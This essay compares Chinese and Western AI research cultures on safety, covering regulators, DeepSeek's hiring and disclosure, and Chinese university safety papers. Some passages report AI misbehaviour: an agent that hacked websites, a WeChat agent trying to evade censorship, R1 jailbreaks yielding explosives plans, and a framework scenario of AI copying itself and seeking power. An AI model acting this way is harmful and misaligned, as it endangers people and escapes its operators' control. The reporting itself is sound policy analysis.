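# Chinese and Western AI research cultures in the debate over AI safety and governance

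## Research culture, incentives and the labs being compared

The United States and China are the two main centres of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and proposals for international rules on AI safety depend heavily on what each side expects of the other. Those expectations are often expressed as claims about national research cultures, such as that Chinese laboratories are more careless than Western ones, more obedient to the state, or more set on winning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety and governance group Concordia AI, the American host Nathan Labenz recalls discussions in Berkeley that took "China doesn't care about AI safety" as a premise. Some participants were technical staff at leading developers. There is similar distrust in China, where, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It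 'Fear Marketing'*, media reports describe American warnings about AI as a ploy by companies trying to keep their lead.

Both stories attribute a lab's behavior to its country. When a Chinese lab and a Western lab behave differently, it matters whether culture is the reason, because each possible cause calls for a different remedy. Exchange visits and shared codes of conduct may change what researchers think is proper, but they will do little for a lab that skips safety tests because it has too few chips.

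### Four explanations of a difference

A national research culture consists of the norms, career rules and habits of disclosure and dissent that many researchers in one country share. A norm is what researchers regard as proper conduct, whether or not anyone rewards it. An incentive is a reward or penalty that a market, state, employer or career system attaches to a choice. Norms and incentives are easy to confuse from outside because they can lead to the same behavior. Two researchers may both report a model's failures, one because hiding them would be shameful and the other because the promotion committee counts papers. Career rules are part of a research culture and also work as incentives, so a difference that looks deeply cultural may disappear when a ministry changes a promotion rule.

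Differences that look national can also come from whether a lab leads at the frontier or follows, and from the staff, money and chips it has available, including for safety work. American labs mostly lead and mostly have more chips, so the effects of position and resources can be mistaken for effects of nationality.

Suppose two labs, North and South, are in different countries. North publishes a safety evaluation with every new model, which tests it for harmful outputs, weak safeguards or dangerous capabilities. South, which is smaller and some months behind, publishes none. How South would respond to a change in circumstances depends on why it doesn't publish them.

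| Why South publishes no tests | A new law with fines | More money, no conditions | South takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms: its researchers do not see publishing tests as part of their job | Publishes the legal minimum | No change | No change |
| Incentives: publication earns nothing, and bad results cost customers | Publishes as fully as the fines make worthwhile | No change | Changes only if customers or officials demand more of a leader |
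| Position: it relies on the leader's tests and thinks the serious dangers lie further ahead | Publishes, mostly reusing North's tests | Spends the money on catching up | Begins its own testing unprompted |
| Resources: it cannot spare the people or chips | Publishes late and thinly | Begins testing and publishing | No change unless the lead brings in money |

The legal test is the weakest of these, because South publishes something under every explanation and only the quality of the work differs. The tests based on money and on which lab leads separate the explanations better. In real labs, though, these factors seldom change one at a time, because a lab that takes the lead tends to attract investors and regulators in the same months.

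Writers on China have defended all four explanations. Kuo gives the plainest version of the cultural explanation in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, arguing that Chinese culture treats AI as part of nature, while Westerners tend to imagine apocalypse. A claim that broad doesn't explain why one Chinese lab publishes a test and another does not. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, also finds that fear of human extinction has little place in Chinese tech culture, but attributes this largely to circumstances. Chinese companies have limited computing power and progress more slowly, so they expect rapid AI self-improvement to be a long way off. In Chan's account, an attitude that looks like a norm depends on resources and position, and it could change quickly if they did.

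In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links Beijing's concern about AI safety to how close Chinese models are to the frontier. Lu argues that decision-makers in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and that Xi Jinping gave AI risk a prominent place in a July 2026 speech as the models neared the frontier. The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence concerns what leaders say rather than what labs do, and Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

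ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* makes the fullest case for the resources explanation, calling the main bottleneck "not ideological but material". Graduates in Beijing who want to work on AI safety find hardly any paid jobs outside a PhD. Chinese charities received roughly $21 billion in donations in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States, and little of the Chinese money reaches independent safety groups. This explains the shortage of such groups better than it explains the conduct of companies with their own revenue. Companies are instead short of computing power. tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, a second-hand account, reports former DeepSeek researcher Tu Jinhao as saying that most of it goes into training because of the drive to catch up with the United States. Tu's remark supports both the resources explanation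 and one based on competition, since a company that is behind might still put all its chips into catching up if it had twice as many.

Incentives pull in more than one direction. Chinese labs need the state's permission to offer a chatbot to the public, which rewards control over what the chatbot says. The market rewards speed. Introducing the final text of a Chinese national standard, the translators of CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* doubted that officials could enforce its stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition" in the industry. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.)

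Labs' own explanations do not always separate research norms from limited resources. The China analyst Alex Colville visited several Chinese labs in May 2026 and described the trip in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Technicians at the start-up Moonshot told the visitors that AI safety research was "overrated", and that with so little computing power they had no need to study the dangers of superintelligence. Their remarks express both a norm and a shortage, and an interview cannot show which came first.

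### The labs and their regulators

Labenz describes the two countries' AI industries as similarly structured, with ambitious start-ups competing against large technology groups. But leading Chinese developers increasingly publish open weights, a model's learned parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs private. According to Tse, the technology and policy worlds are closely intertwined in Chinese cities, while Silicon Valley and Washington are culturally far apart.

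Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains models, and also chairs the working group that drafts national AI safety standards. Different parts of the state have different priorities. Colville found that the labs side with the economic planners, who want fast growth, but need permits from the internet regulator, which enforces the Party's line. In October 2026 two more ministries issued draft export controls on advanced AI, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses.

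| Organisation | What it is | Nearest Western counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up, an offshoot of the investment firm High-Flyer | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up; Kimi models | The same |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Beijing developer with a Hong Kong listing; GLM models | The same |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou commerce and cloud group; Qwen models | Google DeepMind, Meta |
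| ByteDance | Developer of TikTok; Doubao chatbot | Meta, Google DeepMind |
| Tencent | Shenzhen group behind WeChat | Meta |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute with a safety programme; InternLM models | No close match |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator; runs filing (*bei'an*), the testing, review and registration of public generative AI services | No close match |
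| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission | Industry ministry and economic planner; both promote AI | No close match |
| TC260 | National committee for cybersecurity standards, including AI safety | US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in part |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutes, launched in February 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
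| Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology | Drafted the export controls of October 2026 | US Commerce Department |

CnAISDA shows why giving different institutions the same label can be misleading. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits it with elevating experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. But ChinaTalk points out that it began without its own budget or staff and drew on people already employed elsewhere.

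### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English tends to use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen faults and "security" for deliberate attack or abuse, so a translator has to choose. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of an earlier draft of the same standard, explains its choice in a note. The Chinese drafters had supplied an English title containing "security", but CSET preferred "safety" in most places because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security", although the paper's discussion of the subject starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking, which most English-speaking researchers would class as safety.

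English readers may not realize that "AI safety" rules can cover content safety, which means keeping a model's outputs within legal, social and, in China, political limits. The draft standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the image of the state. The statement that China has binding AI safety rules is therefore true but may mislead foreign readers. NDTV reports that Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

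*Anquan* covers more than censorship. A September 2024 safety framework, drawn up under the CAC's guidance, includes a scenario in which a future AI system obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This matches Western researchers' understanding of loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. The official word for "controllability" is similarly broad. Its possible senses include political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum. The commerce ministry could have meant any of these when it defended its draft export rules as a matter of "safety and controllability", as quoted in The Straits Times'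 *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Such different dangers may fit under one heading partly because of assumptions about the state's role. Hellström (2025), in *Security*, explains that Chinese official usage treats the state as the chief guarantor of people's security, while Western discussion of human security also treats it as a possible threat. A regulator who holds the Chinese official view has no reason to separate protecting the public from protecting the government. When comparing labs, it is safest to name the harm (a banned political answer, a bioweapon recipe, an agent that escapes its test environment) rather than use the umbrella term.

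### Misunderstanding or disagreement

In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu argued that people often underrate how much misunderstanding, compared with fundamental disagreement, undermines trust between cultures over AI, though they accepted that fundamental disagreements exist. They observed that claims about clashing Eastern and Western values often lack evidence, and that the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 name much the same values as Western documents, including privacy, dignity, fairness and transparency. They also traced specific errors on both sides. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told listeners that China meant to dominate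 the industry. Chinese observers often treated the United States as if it represented the whole West.

They argued that the two sides could agree on practical rules without sharing a philosophy, since people can accept the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. They therefore recommended more translation, exchanges of young researchers and conferences that move between continents. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh cited as a precedent the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking through the Cold War while their governments barely cooperated.

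The strongest objection is that the shared vocabulary does not amount to agreement. Colville made it in 2025 for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Seventeen Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, which some Western analysts took as a sign of convergence. Ten of the seventeen also contributed to the national standard that puts political content first, and Colville infers that *anquan* in the pledge probably means what it means in the standard. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's care for ethnic cultures, while Alibaba's named some and added official talking points. If Colville is right, a better translation would reveal a real disagreement.

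Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) held that widely adopted AI ethics frameworks often fail to carry over between cultures because they build in particular cultural assumptions about harm and fairness. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also points to a conflict of interests, which shared terminology could not resolve. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

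The objection is strongest against treating similar-sounding principles as evidence of agreement, although the 2020 paper had already warned that countries may rank the same principles differently. It is weaker against the idea of an overlapping consensus, because an official who worries about social order and an engineer who worries about runaway software can both want an AI agent to stay inside its test environment. Tse told Reuters, in a report The Standard carried, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

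Misperception has persisted even though information is no longer scarce. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian blames anxiety, which makes people seize on selective evidence. This supports the 2020 diagnosis but casts some doubt on the cure, since better information was already available.

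### Rules for a fair comparison

Comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic means comparing China with the United States, but also a follower with a leader and a lab that publishes its weights with one that does not. A fair test would compare start-ups with start-ups and followers with followers, in the same year and on the same kind of release. Mistral or xAI may be a better match for DeepSeek than Anthropic is.

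Comparisons between labs also depend on what is measured. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades, but cautioned that it scores self-governance and information-sharing, norms "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". Mint's *How is China guarding its AI models?* points out that the Chinese state imposes some safeguards that American companies adopt voluntarily, so a count of voluntary pledges misses those safeguards in China. Chinese industry insiders quoted in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* object to any judgement by Western standards. This objection has force against a score for corporate disclosure but very little against a test of whether a model will help to make a weapon, because the harm is the same in either country.

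Differences within a country deserve as much attention as differences between countries, because a difference that is as sharp between two Beijing labs as between Beijing and San Francisco is unlikely to have a national explanation. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that a single index failed one company each from the United States, China and Europe. Colville found Z.ai and Moonshot informal, with models fairly willing to discuss human rights in China, while the models of Alibaba and DeepSeek were closer to the Party line. Researchers' training also crosses national borders. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) reports that algorithm designers in China, the United States and the European Union study a common curriculum, and that many Chinese researchers who take graduate degrees abroad do not return within five years.

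Finally, AI firms that don't disclose safety work may still be doing it. Five of China's ten leading AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a count by Concordia cited by NDTV. The other five may have tested without publishing the results, or not tested at all. One developer told Colville's group that his team had built an internal safety framework for agents, partly from the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Outsiders learned of the framework through that conversation and cannot judge its quality without seeing it.

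## How DeepSeek hires, works and publishes

DeepSeek is the Chinese lab best known abroad, and it is unusual in several ways. For three years its founder's hedge fund paid for it. It has hired mostly young people, who apparently leave work in the early evening, and it releases its models for free. It has also published far less than its American rivals about the risks its models might pose. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has explained many of these choices himself, though he gave his most revealing account to people he was trying to raise money from.

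### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a Hangzhou fund that trades using mathematical models. In a 2023 interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer*, he said that the fund's work on large AI models had no direct link to finance, so he had created a separate company for it. High-Flyer funded the company and owned 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a reserve that no other Chinese company outside the technology giants had. Asked about fundraising in a July 2024 interview, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that money had never been the problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

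Liang met a few investors in 2023 and proposed capping their returns, but none of them invested, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned English summary of a Chinese press article. So until 2026, no outside shareholder could press DeepSeek for a product or a safety policy.

DeepSeek's first outside round, in 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Sinocism (2026), a newsletter that translated a Chinese account of the deal, lists 20 billion yuan from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 1 billion from the national AI investment fund. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues call DeepSeek "partially state-owned" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from Shanghai's World AI Conference. That is true, but if the national fund paid the same price as the other investors, it bought only about a quarter of one percent of the company. The Chinese state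 already had stronger means of influence before the deal than a shareholding of that size.

### Hours and management

Most of what outsiders know about daily life at DeepSeek comes from a four-hour meeting whose minutes leaked in July 2026. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, describes the audience as staff, but the questions in the transcript that The Low Down translated are plainly those of investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also treats it as an investor meeting. Liang therefore had a reason to make the workplace sound good. He has not confirmed the recording, but days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective backers that it was suspending a second funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

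"We generally don't work overtime," Liang told the meeting. Staff have no KPIs (numerical performance targets), and he hopes that assigned work takes up no more than half of their time. He argued that people under pressure cannot do research. Some months before the leak, LabIndex reported that most employees leave between six and seven, that nobody clocks in, and that Liang thinks tired people make decisions that waste scarce chips. The LabIndex report offers some corroboration, although both accounts may come from the company.

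Chinese technology firms are usually expected to keep a "996" schedule, from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. China outlawed the schedule in 2021, yet Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com have all credited their rise partly to such hours. Royle also reports that Western investors now recommend it, and that one partner at the venture firm Index Ventures calls it "the new startup standard". LabIndex estimates that engineers at Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance work 70 to 80 hours a week. Even if that estimate is rough, long hours are common at both Chinese and American labs, and DeepSeek is an exception in both countries.

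DeepSeek gives its researchers some freedom, but its management is very centralised. In 2024 Liang said that anyone on the team could use the training chips without approval. One young researcher's private interest led to multi-head latent attention, a design that cut the memory a model needs to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. Once the idea looked promising, DeepSeek formed a team around it, which needed months to make it work. But the research side has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and Liang attends every team's meetings. Researchers also do not spend all their time following their curiosity. Liang told investors that about half of the core researchers were labelling training data, because DeepSeek could not afford to buy enough of it.

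If Liang's account is right, a DeepSeek researcher who wanted to test a model for dangerous abilities could simply start. LabIndex lists side projects on feeding text to a model as images, continual learning and ideas from brain science, but none on dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) never came up in the four hours. Investors chose the questions, so this omission is weaker evidence than the researchers' choice of projects. Both suggest that safety testing earns a researcher little respect inside the lab.

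### Young recruits

Liang described his staff in 2024 as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from overseas. He had explained his hiring a year earlier, saying that experienced people suit short-term goals (quoted in Fortune, 2025). LabIndex cites an analysis of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of models, which found that over 70 percent were under 30 and over 70 percent had no doctorate.

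A study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford looked at a larger group of 271 DeepSeek authors and found that 145 had spent their whole careers in China, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 인재 파이프라인, 미국이 배우기 시작했다*. The "all local" claim was therefore true of one team, but nearly half of the wider group had some experience abroad. According to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), the study's American researchers concluded that visa curbs and export controls cannot by themselves close the gap with a country that trains such people at home.

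Liang's preference for hiring beginners, which had looked like a philosophy, gave way once DeepSeek had large systems to run. In June 2026 the company wanted to "at least double the size of every department", Hale (2026) reported in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*. In September it advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years' experience. Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, found no research job among them.

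### Headcount, pay and mobility

Qian estimates that DeepSeek had one twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. LabIndex counts about 200 people at DeepSeek around March 2026, which would give Anthropic about 4,000. *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 on figures from the Wall Street Journal, gives OpenAI the same headcount in 2025, so the ratio is plausible. However, 200 may be low given the 271 authors covered by the Hoover study, unless many of them were interns or have left. The ratio is also out of date after the hiring of 2026.

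Qian also claims that Chinese labs pay about one eighth of what American labs pay. That is a fair figure for total pay including stock, but it is misleading for a new graduate's salary. World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才* reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer with a Hong Kong listing, paid its employees an average of about $203,000 in 2025, while OpenAI advertised base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000. On salary alone the gap is at most about twofold. But OpenAI's staff also received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each that year, which widens the gap to roughly nine to one. For early-career researchers, the research group Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice as much as DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power.

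The pay gap can vanish at the top of the Chinese market. In April 2026 the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance had hired Guo Daya, a core author of DeepSeek's R1 model, for what could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, repeated the figure but said it depended on the value of stock options. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin group, then denied the figure, according to Воробьева (2026), in *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post. He added that staff on ByteDance's model team, Seed, could in theory earn hundreds of millions of yuan from their options after four years, which is the same order of magnitude as the sum he denied. The figure is best read as a possible outcome for one top researcher and is weak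 evidence about ordinary pay.

Researchers move between Chinese labs more readily than they return from America. Tencent hired a core author of DeepSeek's first language model in late 2025, and LabIndex names three other departures but reports no exodus. DeepSeek staff had begun to ask what their stock options were worth when the company had no valuation, which gave Liang a reason to raise money. Qian notes that of every 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Seed tries to offer 50 percent more than OpenAI or Anthropic when it competes with them for a researcher. Moonshot and MiniMax now recruit in the United States, while DeepSeek still hires mainly in China.

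Headcount probably matters more than pay for safety work. Five testers would be 2.5 percent of a 200-person lab and about 0.1 percent of a 4,000-person one. At DeepSeek, they would come from a group that rivals are trying to hire and that already spends much of its time labelling data.

### Openness and the price war

In 2024 Liang defended publishing DeepSeek's methods and open weights by arguing that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that the company's lasting value is in a team that learns by doing the work. He said engineers enjoy seeing others build on their ideas, and the respect they earn helps with recruitment. He also thought that China had lived for decades off other people's technical advances and should begin to contribute. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Businesses do pay DeepSeek to run the models for them, however, and Liang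 told investors that this could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. None of his reasons concerns letting outsiders check a model for danger, and a lab can publish details of its architecture while disclosing almost nothing about safety.

A price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek priced V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), about one seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product five days later. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its own best model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit, and that the tech giants, whose costs were higher, had returned to the internet industry's habit of using subsidies to attract users.

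Two years later the price war was still going on. *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites tests in which a demanding task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the same article, an analyst describes Chinese providers as "trapped in a brutal price war". Liang told investors that the United States had perhaps three companies building such models and China far too many, and that three or four would remain. Buyers who compare cost per task cannot see whether a lab spent a month on safety tests, so a lab in this competition loses the month and gains nothing for it. American labs are also tempted to skip such tests, though they have fewer rivals and charge higher prices.

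### How a chip shortage could crowd out testing

Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that American chip controls make AI less safe. The controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei's substitutes are about two generations behind. Labs therefore rent Nvidia chips abroad for their largest training runs, and their engineers spend time adapting models to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek received 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the big internet companies, and according to the leaked minutes Liang said that it can also "acquire some noncompliant chips". Less efficient methods make the shortage worse. In 2024 Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. Safety tests need the same chips as training, experiments and paying customers. A lab that has to cut something, they argue,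 will cut whatever brings in the least money, and where neither customers nor regulators ask for tests of catastrophic risks, it will cut those tests first.

Each step is believable, but the last step depends as much on incentives as on chips. The people making the argument also want the controls lifted. Some kinds of tests cost far more than others.

| Kind of test | What it mainly uses | Would a chip shortage stop it? |
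|---|---|---|
| Thousands of fixed questions that invite harmful answers | Short runs of the finished model; automatic grading | Hardly |
| Agents at work in a sealed test environment | Many longer runs; engineers to build the environment | In part |
| Retraining a model to strip out its refusals, then measuring what it can do | Chips suited to training; specialists | Quite possibly |
| Trials of whether a model helps people with dangerous laboratory work | Expert staff, volunteers and months of time | No, but money and staff might |

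Running 10,000 agent tasks would cost about $300 at V4 Flash's price. Even at Claude Fable 5's price, it would cost $31,500, before staff costs. Most tests also only involve running a finished model (inference), and Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for the initial training of large models. Basic safety tests therefore don't need the scarcest chips. Scarcity can explain why a Chinese lab lacks a large programme of expert trials, but not why it hasn't published a table of results on harmful questions.

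### What visitors heard

In May 2026, Alex Colville toured Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud, with a group of British and American specialists. He warns readers of China Chatbot that his sources were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The visitors met only a few people at each company, sometimes in conference rooms where they felt like foreign dignitaries. The Beijing News then quoted an anonymous source who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

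Praise for a company's own safety culture would be weak evidence in a staged meeting, but Colville's hosts also made admissions that are more credible because they reflected badly on them in front of a foreign audience. One researcher said that Chinese evaluation benchmarks were not considered reliable. A developer admitted that his team's main difficulty was stopping its agent from hacking websites, a problem the team had been working on for months before the internet regulator issued its opinions on agents. When Colville tested an agent that Tencent had put into WeChat, it tried to get past China's internet censorship to find information. He blames pressure to ship such products quickly. He found the same habit of dealing with problems later at every lab, "including those with significant compute resources", which counts against the argument that a shortage of chips is the cause.

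Graylin and colleagues, who talked to people at the Shanghai conference two months later, found that the leading labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. They describe Shanghai AI Laboratory as an exception, where engineers test models throughout development. Its state backing and safety programme give its staff reasons to do this work that Moonshot's staff lack.

### What the referees of *Nature* changed

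In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek wrote almost nothing about safety. It mentioned a final round of training to make the model helpful and harmless, and noted briefly that safety training had made R1 refuse some factual questions in Chinese, which lowered a test score. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, which made R1 the first widely used large language model to pass independent peer review.

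Eight referees reviewed the paper and asked for, among other things, clearer information on training data and safety. The published version has an ethics statement and a long safety report in its supplementary material. The report compares R1 with rival models on public tests of harmful and biased answers. It also covers DeepSeek's own test questions, tests in dozens of languages, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. DeepSeek conceded that such tricks could draw out dangerous material, including plans for making explosives, and that anyone with the weights could retrain the model to weaken its protections. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with an outside filter that checks conversations, which people who download the weights have to supply themselves.

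The closest American comparison is the system card for OpenAI's o1, the model that DeepSeek wanted R1 to match. A system card is a company's own account of how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI published this one in December 2024, on the day it released the full model. The card covered catastrophic misuse more fully than DeepSeek's report, with tests related to biological and chemical weapons and to hacking, and it included work by two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI still decided what went into it, and no referee could require changes. *Nature*'s referees could insist on answers from DeepSeek, but by the time the reviewed paper appeared, people had been downloading R1 for eight months.

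In September 2025, DeepSeek was still short of chips and behind the American leaders. Since January, however, referees had asked about safety, and a prestigious publication depended on the answers. DeepSeek may have done some of the testing before they asked, since Chinese rules require tests of a chatbot's content before launch. In that case, the review changed what DeepSeek disclosed more than what it did. Either way, the company could spare the people and chips to produce a safety report.

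### Which explanation fits

Incentives best explain the attitude to safety at Chinese labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba differ in their working hours, their hiring and how they treat visitors, yet people who have visited Chinese labs describe much the same attitude across them, which is to do what the rules require and leave the rest for later. The firms share a market that rewards speed and low prices, and a regulator concerned mainly with content. DeepSeek also disclosed more when *Nature* offered it a reward for doing so.

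A shared national norm could produce the same uniformity, and norms do matter inside DeepSeek, where researchers had free time and open access to chips but seem to have used them on other questions. However, DeepSeek readily disclosed more in response to eight referees, which a company deeply averse to disclosure would not have done. Being a follower probably adds to its neglect of safety, since its founder talks as if the powerful systems worth worrying about were still some way off. A lack of resources explains the absence of expensive tests but not of cheap ones. All 150 posts that DeepSeek advertised after its 2026 funding round were for engineers to build and run its platforms, services and agents, which gives a first hint of what more money would change.

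## Chinese university research on AI safety

Most of China's published research on AI safety comes from universities rather than companies such as DeepSeek. The number of papers has grown quickly since 2023, which may reflect researchers' concern about the dangers, pressure on professors to publish, or both.

Chinese scientists discussed AI safety well before 2023. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the risks of AGI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that the paper's list of dangers roughly matches earlier Western lists, but that its argument is unfocused. Huang and his co-authors propose using evolutionary algorithms to give a machine human values, then call this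 extremely difficult a paragraph later.

### Counting the papers

Concordia AI, the Beijing group that Brian Tse runs, keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of six papers a month over the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. *Nathan Goes to China*, Nathan Labenz's account for Cognitive Revolution of a two-week visit in July 2026, put the figure at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz describes this as a more than tenfold rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023, but it is about ninefold from Concordia's published average of six.

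The database covers preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. Papers must deal with large models or with AI for scientific research. This rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models, which are common in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Topics covered include alignment (making a system's behavior match human intentions), resistance to attack, watermarks, deepfake detection and tests for dangerous abilities. Concordia leaves out autonomous weapons and the protection of data and model weights from theft, so its definition of safety is much narrower than *anquan*.

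In 2024 Concordia identified 11 key Chinese AI safety research groups, mostly at universities. Two were less clearly Chinese, since one belonged to Microsoft Research Asia and the other was a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month, so China's total is in the same range or a few times smaller. But China publishes far more AI research overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share of the world's AI publications in 2025 at 35.91 percent, against 12.01 percent for the United States. Safety is therefore probably a smaller part of AI research in China than in the United States, even if the numbers of safety papers are close.

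A paper count is a poor measure of quality, since a hasty preprint counts as much as a paper based on two years of careful experiments. Concordia tried to judge quality by looking at the papers' senior researchers. It found that eight of the 11 groups had at least one who had won or been nominated for a major conference's best-paper award, or who ranked among the most cited 2 percent of their field. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging, and a professor may have earned the citations in computer vision ten years before writing anything about AI safety.

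The count is even weaker evidence of influence on companies, because a Chinese university can publish many tests for dangerous behavior without any developer running them before a release. Some companies do follow the subject closely. Labenz reports that one large Chinese technology firm has an AI agent that reads American safety discussions and files a daily report. But one researcher told Colville's group that Chinese benchmarks have a poor reputation. A company delaying or retraining a model because of a university's findings would be better evidence of influence.

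### Papers and promotion

Chinese universities long judged scientists largely by how many papers they published in journals listed in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a commercial database, and many also paid them for each paper. *Publish or Impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) examined the reward policies of 100 Chinese universities and found payments ranging from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. In computer science, the most prestigious outlets are conferences. The China Computer Federation grades these A, B or C, and departments commonly use the grades when they hire and promote.

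In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to stop treating counts of papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI) as direct evidence of merit. Promotion committees were supposed to read a few representative works instead. The growth in safety papers began three years later, so cash bonuses are a poor explanation for it unless many universities ignored the order.

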